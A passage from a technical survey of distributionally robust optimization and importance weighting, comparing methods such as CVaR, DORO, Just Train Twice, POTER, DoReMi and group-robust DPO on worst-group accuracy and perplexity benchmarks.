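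The effect is as if each class had $d/2$ fewer examples, which hurts the smaller class more. With 800 majority examples, 200 minority examples and $d = 200$ features, the classical weight is 4 and the new one is 7. If $d$ is at least twice $n_{min}$, no finite weight makes the errors equal. The next table applies their equations to this example, with cluster centres four standard deviations apart.

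| Training data | Minority weight | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| All | 4 | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| All | 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Subsampled to 200 per class | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Weighting clearly beats subsampling here because subsampling discards examples the classifier needs to estimate its 200 parameters. But the new weight barely improves on the classical one for the minority, and it raises the majority's error.

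Stromberg and colleagues call their weight optimal, but the proof assumes that more weight on the minority always lowers the minority's error. This assumption fails in their own equations when there are more features. With 350 features, the formula gives a weight of 25 and an error of 10.3% in both classes, while the classical weight of 4 gives 9.1% for the minority and 5.8% for the majority. A weight of 25 reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 267, which makes the classifier much noisier.

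They also retrained the last layer of image networks on small samples, using weights based on the number of features that captured 99% of the variation, which was only three on CelebA and two on CIFAR-10. With 20 CIFAR-10 images, 9% of them from the minority class, this formula gives a weight of about 21 instead of the classical 10, and the larger weight lowered the worst-class error. The larger weight also helped with 20 CelebA images. With 1,000 CelebA images, where the two formulas nearly agree, the classical weight was still not the best, perhaps because the validation and test images differed slightly.

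## Does DRO help when the groups are unknown or wrongly drawn?

Group DRO, group subsampling and last-layer retraining all need examples labelled by group. Other forms of DRO avoid this by concentrating on the examples with the highest losses. They sometimes beat ERM on the worst group, but they also concentrate on mislabelled examples, and their gains depend heavily on having group labels in the validation set.

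### Averaging the worst losses

CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses. Suppose ten training examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.4 and 3.0. ERM minimizes their average, 0.70. With $\alpha=0.2$, CVaR averages the two highest losses, which gives 2.20. With $\alpha=0.25$, the two highest losses get a weight of 0.4 each and the third-highest gets the remaining 0.2, which gives 1.92.

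An equivalent formula is easier to use in training:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_\eta\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)\right\}.$$

Only losses above the threshold $\eta$ affect the gradient. The chi-square version squares the excess, so it puts even more weight on the very highest losses:

$$\min_\eta\left\{\eta+\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)^2}\right\}.$$

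If every group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, no group's average loss can exceed CVaR at that level. The chi-square version gives the same guarantee when $\rho=\frac12(1/\alpha-1)^2$, but its value is at least as high:

| Smallest group share $\alpha$ | Plain average | CVaR | Chi-square radius $\rho$ | Chi-square value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.22 | 0.5 | 1.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 2.20 | 8 | 3.00 |

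In the second row, the chi-square set is so large that it allows all the probability to fall on the single worst example.

The guarantee can be very loose. If the group of interest consists of the examples with losses of 0.8 and 1.4, its average loss is 1.1, half the CVaR. Training would put equal weight on the example with a loss of 1.4 and the example with a loss of 3.0, which belongs to another group, and no weight on the example with a loss of 0.8.

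### The case for DRO without group labels

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies services that retrain on data from their own users. People tend to stop using a speech recognizer that misunderstands them. Their group then shrinks in the training data, and the next model may serve them even worse. The operator often doesn't know which users belong to which group.

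They simulated this with two groups of equal initial size and a logistic regression that could classify both well. Under ERM, chance differences between the groups grew, and in most runs the shrinking group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds of retraining. Chi-square DRO kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

They also tested an autocomplete system on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. In simulations based on ratings from 1,000 crowd workers, DRO raised median satisfaction among users of the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of those users who would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. The majority's figures fell slightly.

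Duchi and Namkoong (2018) developed a more general theory of this kind of DRO in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They proved convergence guarantees for a convex formulation and showed that robustness sometimes slows learning. In their experiments, DRO often did better on unknown subpopulations and on the hardest examples.

These results may not hold for overparameterized networks. The autocomplete system used bigram models, which predict each word from the one before, and the logistic regression had a limit on the size of its parameters. DRO acts on training losses, which remain substantial in such models but are almost zero in a network that fits every example.

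### Why the classifier may stay the same

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, raised an objection that does not depend on interpolation. They studied DRO over all distributions within a given f-divergence of the training data. F-divergences include the chi-square divergence, and CVaR is a limiting case.

Suppose first that the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The worst-case distribution then puts as much probability as allowed on the errors, whichever group they come from. For CVaR, a classifier with error rate $e$ has a worst-case error of $e/\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1. Ranking classifiers by worst-case error is therefore the same as ranking them by average error, except for ties at 1.

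For example, suppose a minority makes up 10% of the data. Classifier A gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong, so its average error is 10%. Classifier B gets 12% of each group wrong. With $\alpha=0.2$, the CVaR error is 50% for A and 60% for B, so minimizing CVaR selects A, as ERM does. Group DRO minimizes the worst-group error, which is 100% for A and 12% for B, so it selects B.

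For the smoother losses used in training, such as cross-entropy, Hu and colleagues proved that DRO has a solution that predicts the same labels as the best classifier for the training distribution. The proof assumes that the model can represent any function and that the training distribution is known exactly. Suppose 90% of the examples at some input have label 1. If the model predicts label 1, the other 10% have higher losses and gain weight, which makes the model less confident. But if it switched to the other label, the examples with label 1 would have the higher losses, and their extra weight would push it back to label 1.

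With a limited model or finite data, the DRO classifier can differ from the ERM classifier. For models with a single output score, such as binary classifiers, Hu and colleagues proved that every stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more. A steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers but contains no information about groups.

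Their remedy was to let the user define the groups and to allow only the group proportions to change. They compared the methods using linear models on data whose classes contained several subcategories. The table shows the percentage error under the worst allowed change in subcategory proportions.

| Dataset | ERM | DRO without groups | DRO with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 35.6 | 37.8 | 31.1 |
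| Satimage | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 |
| Letter | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
| MNIST | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

DRO without groups did worse than ERM on all four datasets. When the class proportions changed instead, DRO without groups beat ERM on two of eight datasets, while the version given the classes beat ERM on seven.

### When the hardest examples have wrong labels

A correctly trained model has a high loss on a mislabelled example, so DRO gives that example more weight. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of this in *DORO*, using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than ERM and fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch. After they removed the 1,000 hardest of 5,049 training examples, both DRO methods became stable and accurate. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made both unstable and less accurate again, but barely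 affected ERM. The flipped labels are clearer evidence that label errors harm DRO, because the removed examples were not necessarily mislabelled.

DORO discards the fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies CVaR or chi-square DRO to the rest. In the example with ten losses, $\epsilon=0.1$ removes the loss of 3.0, and CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ falls from 2.20 to 1.13. The next table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals. The groups overlap, and CelebA and CivilComments have 16 each.

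| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

Only CelebA shows a large gain over ERM. Plain CVaR already achieved two thirds of that gain but lowered average accuracy by 12 points, while CVaR with DORO lowered it by only two.

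DORO can't distinguish wrong labels from rare but correct examples. On CelebA, the best version of CVaR with DORO discarded 0.5% of each batch, and blond men make up only 0.9% of the training set, so it may have discarded some of the images that mattered most. Zhai and colleagues proved an upper bound on the worst group's loss, but it offers little reassurance here because, with these two percentages, the bound is at least about 25 times the assumed limit on the root-mean-square loss.

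### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice, also looks for hard examples, but only once. It lists the training examples that a first model gets wrong and repeats them several times in the second model's training data. The first model's training has to stop early, because a model that fits every training example would leave the list empty.

On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19% of the list, compared with 1.2% of the training set. More than half of the list consisted of waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds of any kind are fairly rare. Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every listed picture with another from the same group hardly changed the result, so the method seems to work as a rough form of group weighting.

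Keeping the list fixed was also important. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when Liu and colleagues updated the list every 50 epochs, but 77.1% when they updated it every 10, which makes the method more like CVaR. CVaR's selection was unstable. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among its highest-loss examples varied between 1% and 10%. The table compares the methods by worst-group accuracy in per cent.

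| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO, true group labels | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Just Train Twice closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, but the size of that gap depends on how well researchers tune ERM. In the wider search by Idrissi and colleagues, Just Train Twice beat ERM by an average of only 0.6 points on the same four datasets.

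### How much depends on validation labels

All the methods in that table used group labels in the validation set to choose their settings. When the settings for CVaR, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice were chosen without those labels, all three did worse than ERM on Waterbirds and CelebA, but ERM's settings were still chosen with them.

Zhai and colleagues made a fairer comparison on CelebA by changing the rule for choosing which epoch's model to keep. They changed it for every method, including ERM. The DRO methods all used $\alpha=0.2$.

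| Method | Worst-group accuracy, selected with group labels | Worst-group accuracy, selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9 | 45.8 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 |
| CVaR with DORO | 72.2 | 45.4 |
| Chi-square DRO | 63.4 | 20.7 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 65.4 | 22.1 |

Without group labels, no method beat ERM. ERM also came first when models were selected for the lowest validation CVaR. The theorem of Hu and colleagues helps explain this, since ranking models by their error on the worst share of examples amounts to ranking them by average accuracy. A better selection rule would need some assumption about what the groups look like.

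### Newer ways of inferring groups

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, assume that if the spurious feature is strong, an example that contradicts the correlation lies closer to the average of the wrong class than to that of its own. A waterbird on land would lie among the landbirds. Their method splits each class into examples that follow the correlation and examples that contradict it, estimates what the class average would be without the correlation, and uses that estimate to adjust the features and the classifier. In their simple model, the split is exact if the spurious feature is strong enough. With a correlation of 95%, the spurious feature has to be only about 5% larger in scale than the core feature. They report an average improvement of 20% in worst-group accuracy over ERM. When the spurious feature is too weak to split a class, the method leaves that class out.

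Other methods use a small validation set with group labels. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, propose one called POTER, which has four steps:

1. Build a reference set from the labelled validation examples, mostly from minority groups.
2. Within each class, find the cheapest way to move the training examples onto the reference set, where the cost depends on the distance between features from a pretrained network. The solution gives each training example a score $f_i$, which is high if more weight on that example would make the two sets harder to match.
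3. Give each example a weight proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are.
4. Train one model on the weighted loss.

POTER is thus importance weighting with estimated weights. On Waterbirds, the weights averaged 10.2 for waterbirds on land, 6.3 for landbirds on water and 0.31 for landbirds on land. Balancing the groups exactly would require weights of 21.4, 6.5 and 0.34.

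The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) for POTER and several earlier methods. GIC, like Spread Spurious Attribute, infers groups for the training set and then uses them to train a robust model. LEIA is a 2026 method based on low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a model through a small number of extra parameters.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
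| ERM | none | 62.6 | 47.7 | 58.6 |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 83.8 | 81.5 | 69.3 |
| GIC | validation | 86.3 | 89.4 | 72.5 |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | validation | 89.0 | 89.8 | 69.9 |
| LEIA | validation | 90.7 | 85.0 | 72.9 |
| POTER | validation | 90.9 | 90.4 | 71.0 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.6 | 89.3 | 69.0 |

The best of these methods match group DRO without group labels on the training set. Their advantage over ERM is less certain because the ERM baselines are low. Against the better-tuned ERM of Idrissi and colleagues, POTER would lead by only about 5 points on Waterbirds and 11 on CelebA.

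### Label noise and spurious correlations together

Jo and colleagues then flipped a share of the training labels at random. KNN-RAD, the main competitor, corrects labels by looking at similar examples before it retrains the last layer. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
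| | KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| | POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| | KNN-RAD | 83.9 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 70.2 |
| | POTER | 90.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

Group DRO probably performs so badly with noisy labels because errors fill the group where accuracy most needs to improve, waterbirds on land. Flipping 10% of the Waterbirds labels marks about 350 landbirds on land as waterbirds, while only about 50 real waterbirds on land keep their label. If the groups follow the recorded labels, about seven eighths of that group are then mislabeled landbirds. POTER gives these errors little weight because a landbird doesn't resemble the waterbirds in the reference set.

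KNN-RAD failed when the errors were concentrated in the minority groups. With 60% of the minority labels flipped, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 7.5%, compared with 78.3% for POTER. These experiments did not include ERM, so they don't show at what noise level group DRO loses its advantage over standard training. POTER also needs a correctly labeled validation set that represents every group.

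### When a group changes internally

Even with correct group labels, DRO can fail if the examples within a group change between training and testing. For example, if the blond men in CelebA wore glasses only in the test set, no reweighting of the training images could represent the change, because none of them would show a blond man with glasses. CVaR and chi-square DRO have the same limitation.

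In their 2025 paper, Jo and colleagues therefore used a hierarchical ambiguity set, which lets the group proportions change freely and also lets each group's distribution move a limited distance. In practice, the method minimizes

$$\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\;\max_{\|z'-z(x_i)\|\le\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}}\ell\big(h(z'),y_i\big),$$

where $z(x)$ is the list of features that enters the last layer $h$. Each training step moves an example's features in the direction that raises its loss, updates the group weights as in group DRO, and then updates the network. Small groups can move further. On Waterbirds, the limit for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

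A model that fits the original examples perfectly may not minimize this objective, because a shift in features can move an example near the decision boundary to the wrong side. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. In the altered Colored MNIST, the minority digits are rotated by 90 degrees in the test set only.

| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Hierarchical, original | Group DRO, altered | Hierarchical, altered |
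|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 73.1 ± 0.3 | 73.6 ± 0.3 | 65.9 ± 8.2 | 71.8 ± 2.8 |
| Waterbirds | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 90.8 ± 0.2 | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 93.7 ± 0.2 |
| CelebA | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 90.4 ± 0.3 | 59.8 ± 3.2 | 72.1 ± 2.0 |

On the original datasets, the two methods performed nearly equally and far better than ERM, which scored 3.4%, 62.6% and 47.7%. The hierarchical version clearly helped on the altered CelebA, but its accuracy was still 18 points lower than on the original. It also needs group labels for every training example.

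## What changes for language models, whose training loss does not reach zero?

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. Several tokens can plausibly follow the same opening, so even the best possible model has a loss well above zero. The theorems showing that the effect of importance weights vanishes assume a model that fits every example, so they do not cover pretraining, and weights can change the final model. DoReMi, the best-known attempt to use this, chose the proportions of its training text with group DRO and clearly improved a large model, but later tests found its proportions unreliable. There is little evidence so far on DRO in preference tuning and reasoning.

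### Why weights can have a lasting effect

Weights matter when no single model can minimize the loss on every example at once. A positive loss alone does not guarantee this.

Suppose the opening "The service was" is equally common in restaurant reviews and news, but the next word is "slow" 20% of the time in reviews and 1% of the time in news. If a tenth of the training text is reviews and the model can't tell which kind it is reading, its best estimate for "slow" is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%. If the loss is weighted so that both kinds count equally, the best estimate is 10.5%, and more training would not remove this difference.

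A longer passage usually shows what kind of text it is, which reduces this conflict. But a model also has limited capacity, and training uses most of the text only once or a few times. A larger share of reviews therefore gives the model more training in predicting them.

In fine-tuning, by contrast, a model with billions of parameters can fit a few thousand labelled examples, as BERT did with sentence pairs. The theory that the effect of importance weights vanishes during training then becomes relevant again.

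### Topics as groups

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) showed that adding one kind of text to the training data can worsen a model's predictions on another. It measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. Adding nine news sentences to the training data for every review sentence raised its perplexity on reviews to 43.

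Topic CVaR sorts sentences into ten topics by the words they contain and trains on the topics with the highest losses. News is harder to predict than reviews, so using raw losses would put almost all the weight on news. The method therefore subtracts an estimate of each topic's unavoidable loss, using a simple model that predicts each word from the one before.

When reviews made up 10% of the training text, topic CVaR lowered perplexity compared with ERM by 5.5 points on reviews and by about four points on hotel reviews, which were absent from training. Stopping ERM early did not help much. When Oren and colleagues ignored topics and applied CVaR to individual sentences, perplexity rose above 80, because the hardest sentences were often garbled.

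The user has to guess the smallest share of the training text that the test text might resemble. A wrong guess made results worse by two to three points. When the training text consisted entirely of reviews, the most cautious setting was about two points worse than ERM. The experiments did not compare topic CVaR with fixed topic weights, so they do not show whether changing the weights during training was necessary.

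### How DoReMi sets the proportions of training text

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, treated each source of text, such as Wikipedia or GitHub, as a group. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture of sources.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, by group DRO on its excess loss, which is its loss minus the reference model's loss.
3. Average the group weights over the whole of step 2, and train a large model in the standard way on text drawn in those proportions.

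With $L_i$ for the average loss per token on source $i$, the proxy's objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_\alpha\sum_i\alpha_i\left[L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta_{ref})\right],$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. At each step, the algorithm computes the excess loss on every token, replaces negative values with zero and averages the result for each source. It then updates the weights as in ordinary group DRO and mixes in a small equal share for every source.

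For example, suppose the proxy has a loss of 3.5 on legal text and 2.0 on subtitles, while the reference model has losses of 3.4 and 1.5. The excess losses are 0.1 and 0.5. Starting from equal weights, one update with a step size of 1 gives legal text 40% of the weight and subtitles 60%. Using the raw losses would give legal text 82%, even though its small excess loss suggests that there is little left to learn from it.

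Xie and colleagues tested the method on The Pile, a collection of 22 sources. The table shows the average loss per token on validation text. In the "DoReMi mixture" rows, the proxy was as large as the final model for the two smaller sizes and had 280 million parameters for the largest.

| Parameters | Training | Worst source | Average over sources | Sources better than default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
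| 280 million | default mixture | 2.39 | 2.32 | |
| | group DRO (the proxy itself) | 2.33 | 2.27 | 19 of 22 |
| | DoReMi mixture | 2.19 | 2.13 | 22 of 22 |
| 1 billion | default mixture | 1.94 | 1.87 | |
| | group DRO (the proxy itself) | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |
| | DoReMi mixture | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |
| 8 billion | default mixture | 1.71 | 1.64 | |
| | DoReMi mixture | 1.46 | 1.40 | 22 of 22 |

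The 8-billion-parameter model improved on its worst source and on average. After 200,000 steps, its accuracy on five language tasks was 6.5 points higher than the default model's, and it had matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps. Finding the mixture took 8% as much computation as training the 8-billion-parameter model.

Group DRO was much less successful at training the model itself. The 1-billion-parameter proxy did worse than ERM on every source, but its averaged source weights produced a useful mixture. Xie and colleagues suspect that multiplying losses works less well than resampling text. The proxy's source weights also changed throughout training, while the final model's proportions were fixed, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

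The mixture was not very stable across proxy sizes either. The smaller proxy raised the share of one collection of web pages from 11% to 61%, while the larger proxy favoured a different one.

### Do learned mixtures beat equal shares?

The Pile's creators chose its default mixture roughly, which may have made it easy to beat. On a second dataset, where the baseline gave all sources equal shares, one round of DoReMi did only about as well as the baseline. A second round, starting from the first round's weights, matched a mixture that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

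*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods against giving each text source an equal share, using 160-million-parameter models and six combinations of sources. The table gives average test perplexity, where lower is better. In the "short" column, the runs used to choose DoReMi's mixture had a quarter of the usual training budget in total, but the final model trained for the full length.

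| Sources | Equal shares | DoReMi | DoReMi, short | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, Stack Exchange | 16.5 | 16.2 | 16.5 | 16.3 |
| GitHub, C4 (web pages) | 36.0 | 41.3 | 37.8 | 35.7 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | 47.2 | 47.0 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| arXiv, books, Stack Exchange | 35.1 | 34.7 | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| Common Crawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | 48.5 | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| All seven sources | 26.4 | 27.1 | 28.8 | 26.2 |

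DoReMi had better average perplexity than equal shares on three of the six combinations, by less than half a point each time, and was worse by as much as 6.9 points on the others. None of the four other existing methods beat equal shares on all six. These averages do not show how DoReMi affected the worst source.

Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to DoReMi's update, which implicitly assumes that a source's excess loss measures how much training on more text from that source would help, and ignores how that text affects the loss on other sources. Their method, Aioli, measures during training how text from each source changes the loss on every source. It beat equal shares on all six combinations, but by an average of only 0.27 points.

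Shortening the runs used to choose the mixture helped DoReMi on three combinations and hurt it on three. This does not test whether the effect of weights fades with longer training, because the final model's training length stayed the same. To test that, one would train models on different mixtures for increasing lengths of time and check whether the differences between them shrink. No such test seems to have been published for language models.

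Noisy weights are another difficulty. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that DoReMi's weights can swing widely when the model trains on each text only once, so finding a stable mixture may require a large part of the training data. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses similar instability when a model learns from several other models.

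### Tuning on human preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, of which people preferred one. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ with the margin

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^-|x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model, $\pi_{ref}$ is the probability under a fixed copy of the model from before tuning, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss is again logistic, so group weights may lose their influence if the model can rank every pair correctly.

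In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied group DRO to DPO and to identity preference optimization (IPO), a related method with a squared loss. In their main experiment, the groups were five countries, and the preferred response to a survey question was the most common answer in that country. They tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Group-robust IPO had a lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst group than ordinary IPO. Ramesh and colleagues warn that the worst-case objective can lower average performance and offers little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

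The comparison of group DRO with fixed weights used only simulations. Group DRO had a small advantage when the groups differed only in size, and a larger one when they also differed in difficulty. But the simulated model had four parameters for 300 pairs, so it could not fit all the pairs. Gemma-2B could probably fit all of its roughly 2,500 country-specific preferences, so the simulations provide little evidence about how the two methods would compare on it.

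A newer comparison gives less support for group weights. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combined three safeguards: group weights, small adversarial changes to the model's internal representation of the prompt, and a penalty on large margins. Their groups were six clusters of similar prompts and responses, whose proportions changed at test time. The table shows the percentage of pairs that Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, ranked correctly. WDPO, from *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), guards against small shifts in the whole distribution of preference data instead of using groups.

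| Method | No shift, average | No shift, worst group | Group shift, average | Group shift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 77.8 | 81.8 | 76.2 |
| Group weights alone | 84.9 | 77.3 | 83.0 | 76.8 |
| Prompt changes alone | 85.9 | 83.8 | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 84.1 | 82.7 | 78.9 |
| All three safeguards | 87.0 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 81.7 |

Group weights alone raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.6 points under the shift they were designed for, while the prompt changes raised it by 4.3 points. On a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, group weights left worst-group accuracy at 83.4%, and WDPO lowered it to 80.9%. The models are small and the benchmark is artificial, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

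Group weights still make no difference to the optimum under the margin penalty. Jian and Yang show that if up to 1% of the labels could be wrong, the best margin is log 99, or about 4.6, instead of infinity, so the loss stays above zero. But a model that gives every pair this margin minimizes the loss on all of them at once, whatever their weights.

Other versions of robust DPO protect against different shifts:

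- *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) allows the mix of prompts to change.
- *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows only the preference labels to change, on the grounds that developers control the prompts and responses but cannot remove uncertainty about what people prefer.
- *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) does the same for rankings of several responses. It reports better results with noisy labels and little loss of performance with clean ones.

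None of these three defines groups of users, so their results do not show whether the worst-served group benefits. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also cautions that robust DPO can reduce average usefulness and that preference labels may be systematically wrong.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model attempts each problem several times and receives a reward for correct answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, scores attempt $j$ by comparing its reward $r_j$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards for that problem:

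$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\mu}{\sigma+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all attempts succeed or all fail, every score is zero. Apart from a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, the problem then has no effect on training, whatever its weight. Extra weight can therefore help only on problems that the model sometimes solves.

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, grouped about 14,000 training problems by how often the model had recently solved them, and updated the groups as the model improved. One version of their method adjusts the groups' weights. The other gives some groups more attempts than others while keeping the average at four per problem. The table shows the percentage of test problems that Qwen3 models solved at least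 once in eight attempts.

| Model parameters | GRPO | Group weights | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Average accuracy over the eight attempts also rose on all the benchmarks. These results come from the best checkpoint of each run, which may exaggerate the gains. In a smaller test on the MATH dataset, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with the new version.

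Early in training, the weights in the main experiment were higher for partly solved problems than for harder ones that the model almost never solved. Panaganti and colleagues compared their method mainly with uniform training, so a simpler rule that gives more weight to partly solved problems might work just as well.

### What weights computed from text can miss

Importance weighting for text has another problem, however well the model fits its data. Density ratios are impractical to estimate for raw text, so researchers usually compute them from a numerical representation of the text. The weights then miss any change that the representation does not capture, as well as differences outside the text, such as who wrote it.

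Suppose two kinds of mathematics problem have the same representation. Each makes up half the training data, but the second makes up 90% of the test data. The model's loss is 0.2 on the first kind and 0.8 on the second. The correct weights are 0.2 and 1.8, which give the true test loss of 0.74. Weights computed from the representation are 1 for both kinds, which gives an estimate of 0.50.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, bound this error by

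$$|\text{bias}|\le\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

The data determine $\sigma$, the typical error when predicting the loss from the representation, and $\nu$, the root-mean-square weight. The other three depend on the missing information. $C_Y$ measures how much that information would help predict the loss, $C_D$ how much it would change the weights, and $\rho$ how closely those two effects are related. In the example, $\sigma=0.3$, $C_D=0.8$ and the rest are 1, so the bound is 0.24, which equals the error. In practice the user has to guess $C_Y$, $C_D$ and $\rho$, for instance by hiding some known features and measuring the effect.

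Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on altered versions of problems from the MATH dataset. They estimated its accuracy on the altered problems from the original ones, using importance weights and a model that predicts the loss. The estimates were too high, especially when the alterations required different reasoning. For those problems, most of the simpler representations, including BERT's, gave a mean-square weight close to 1, meaning they detected almost no shift.

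They also trained models to minimize the worst case allowed by the bound. This improved results on new data when sentences differed in the emotion the writer intended, and when hate-speech detection moved from Reddit to another site, Gab. In both cases, results eventually got worse as they assumed more missing information. The models were linear and used simple text features, so the benefit for fine-tuning a large language model is still unknown.
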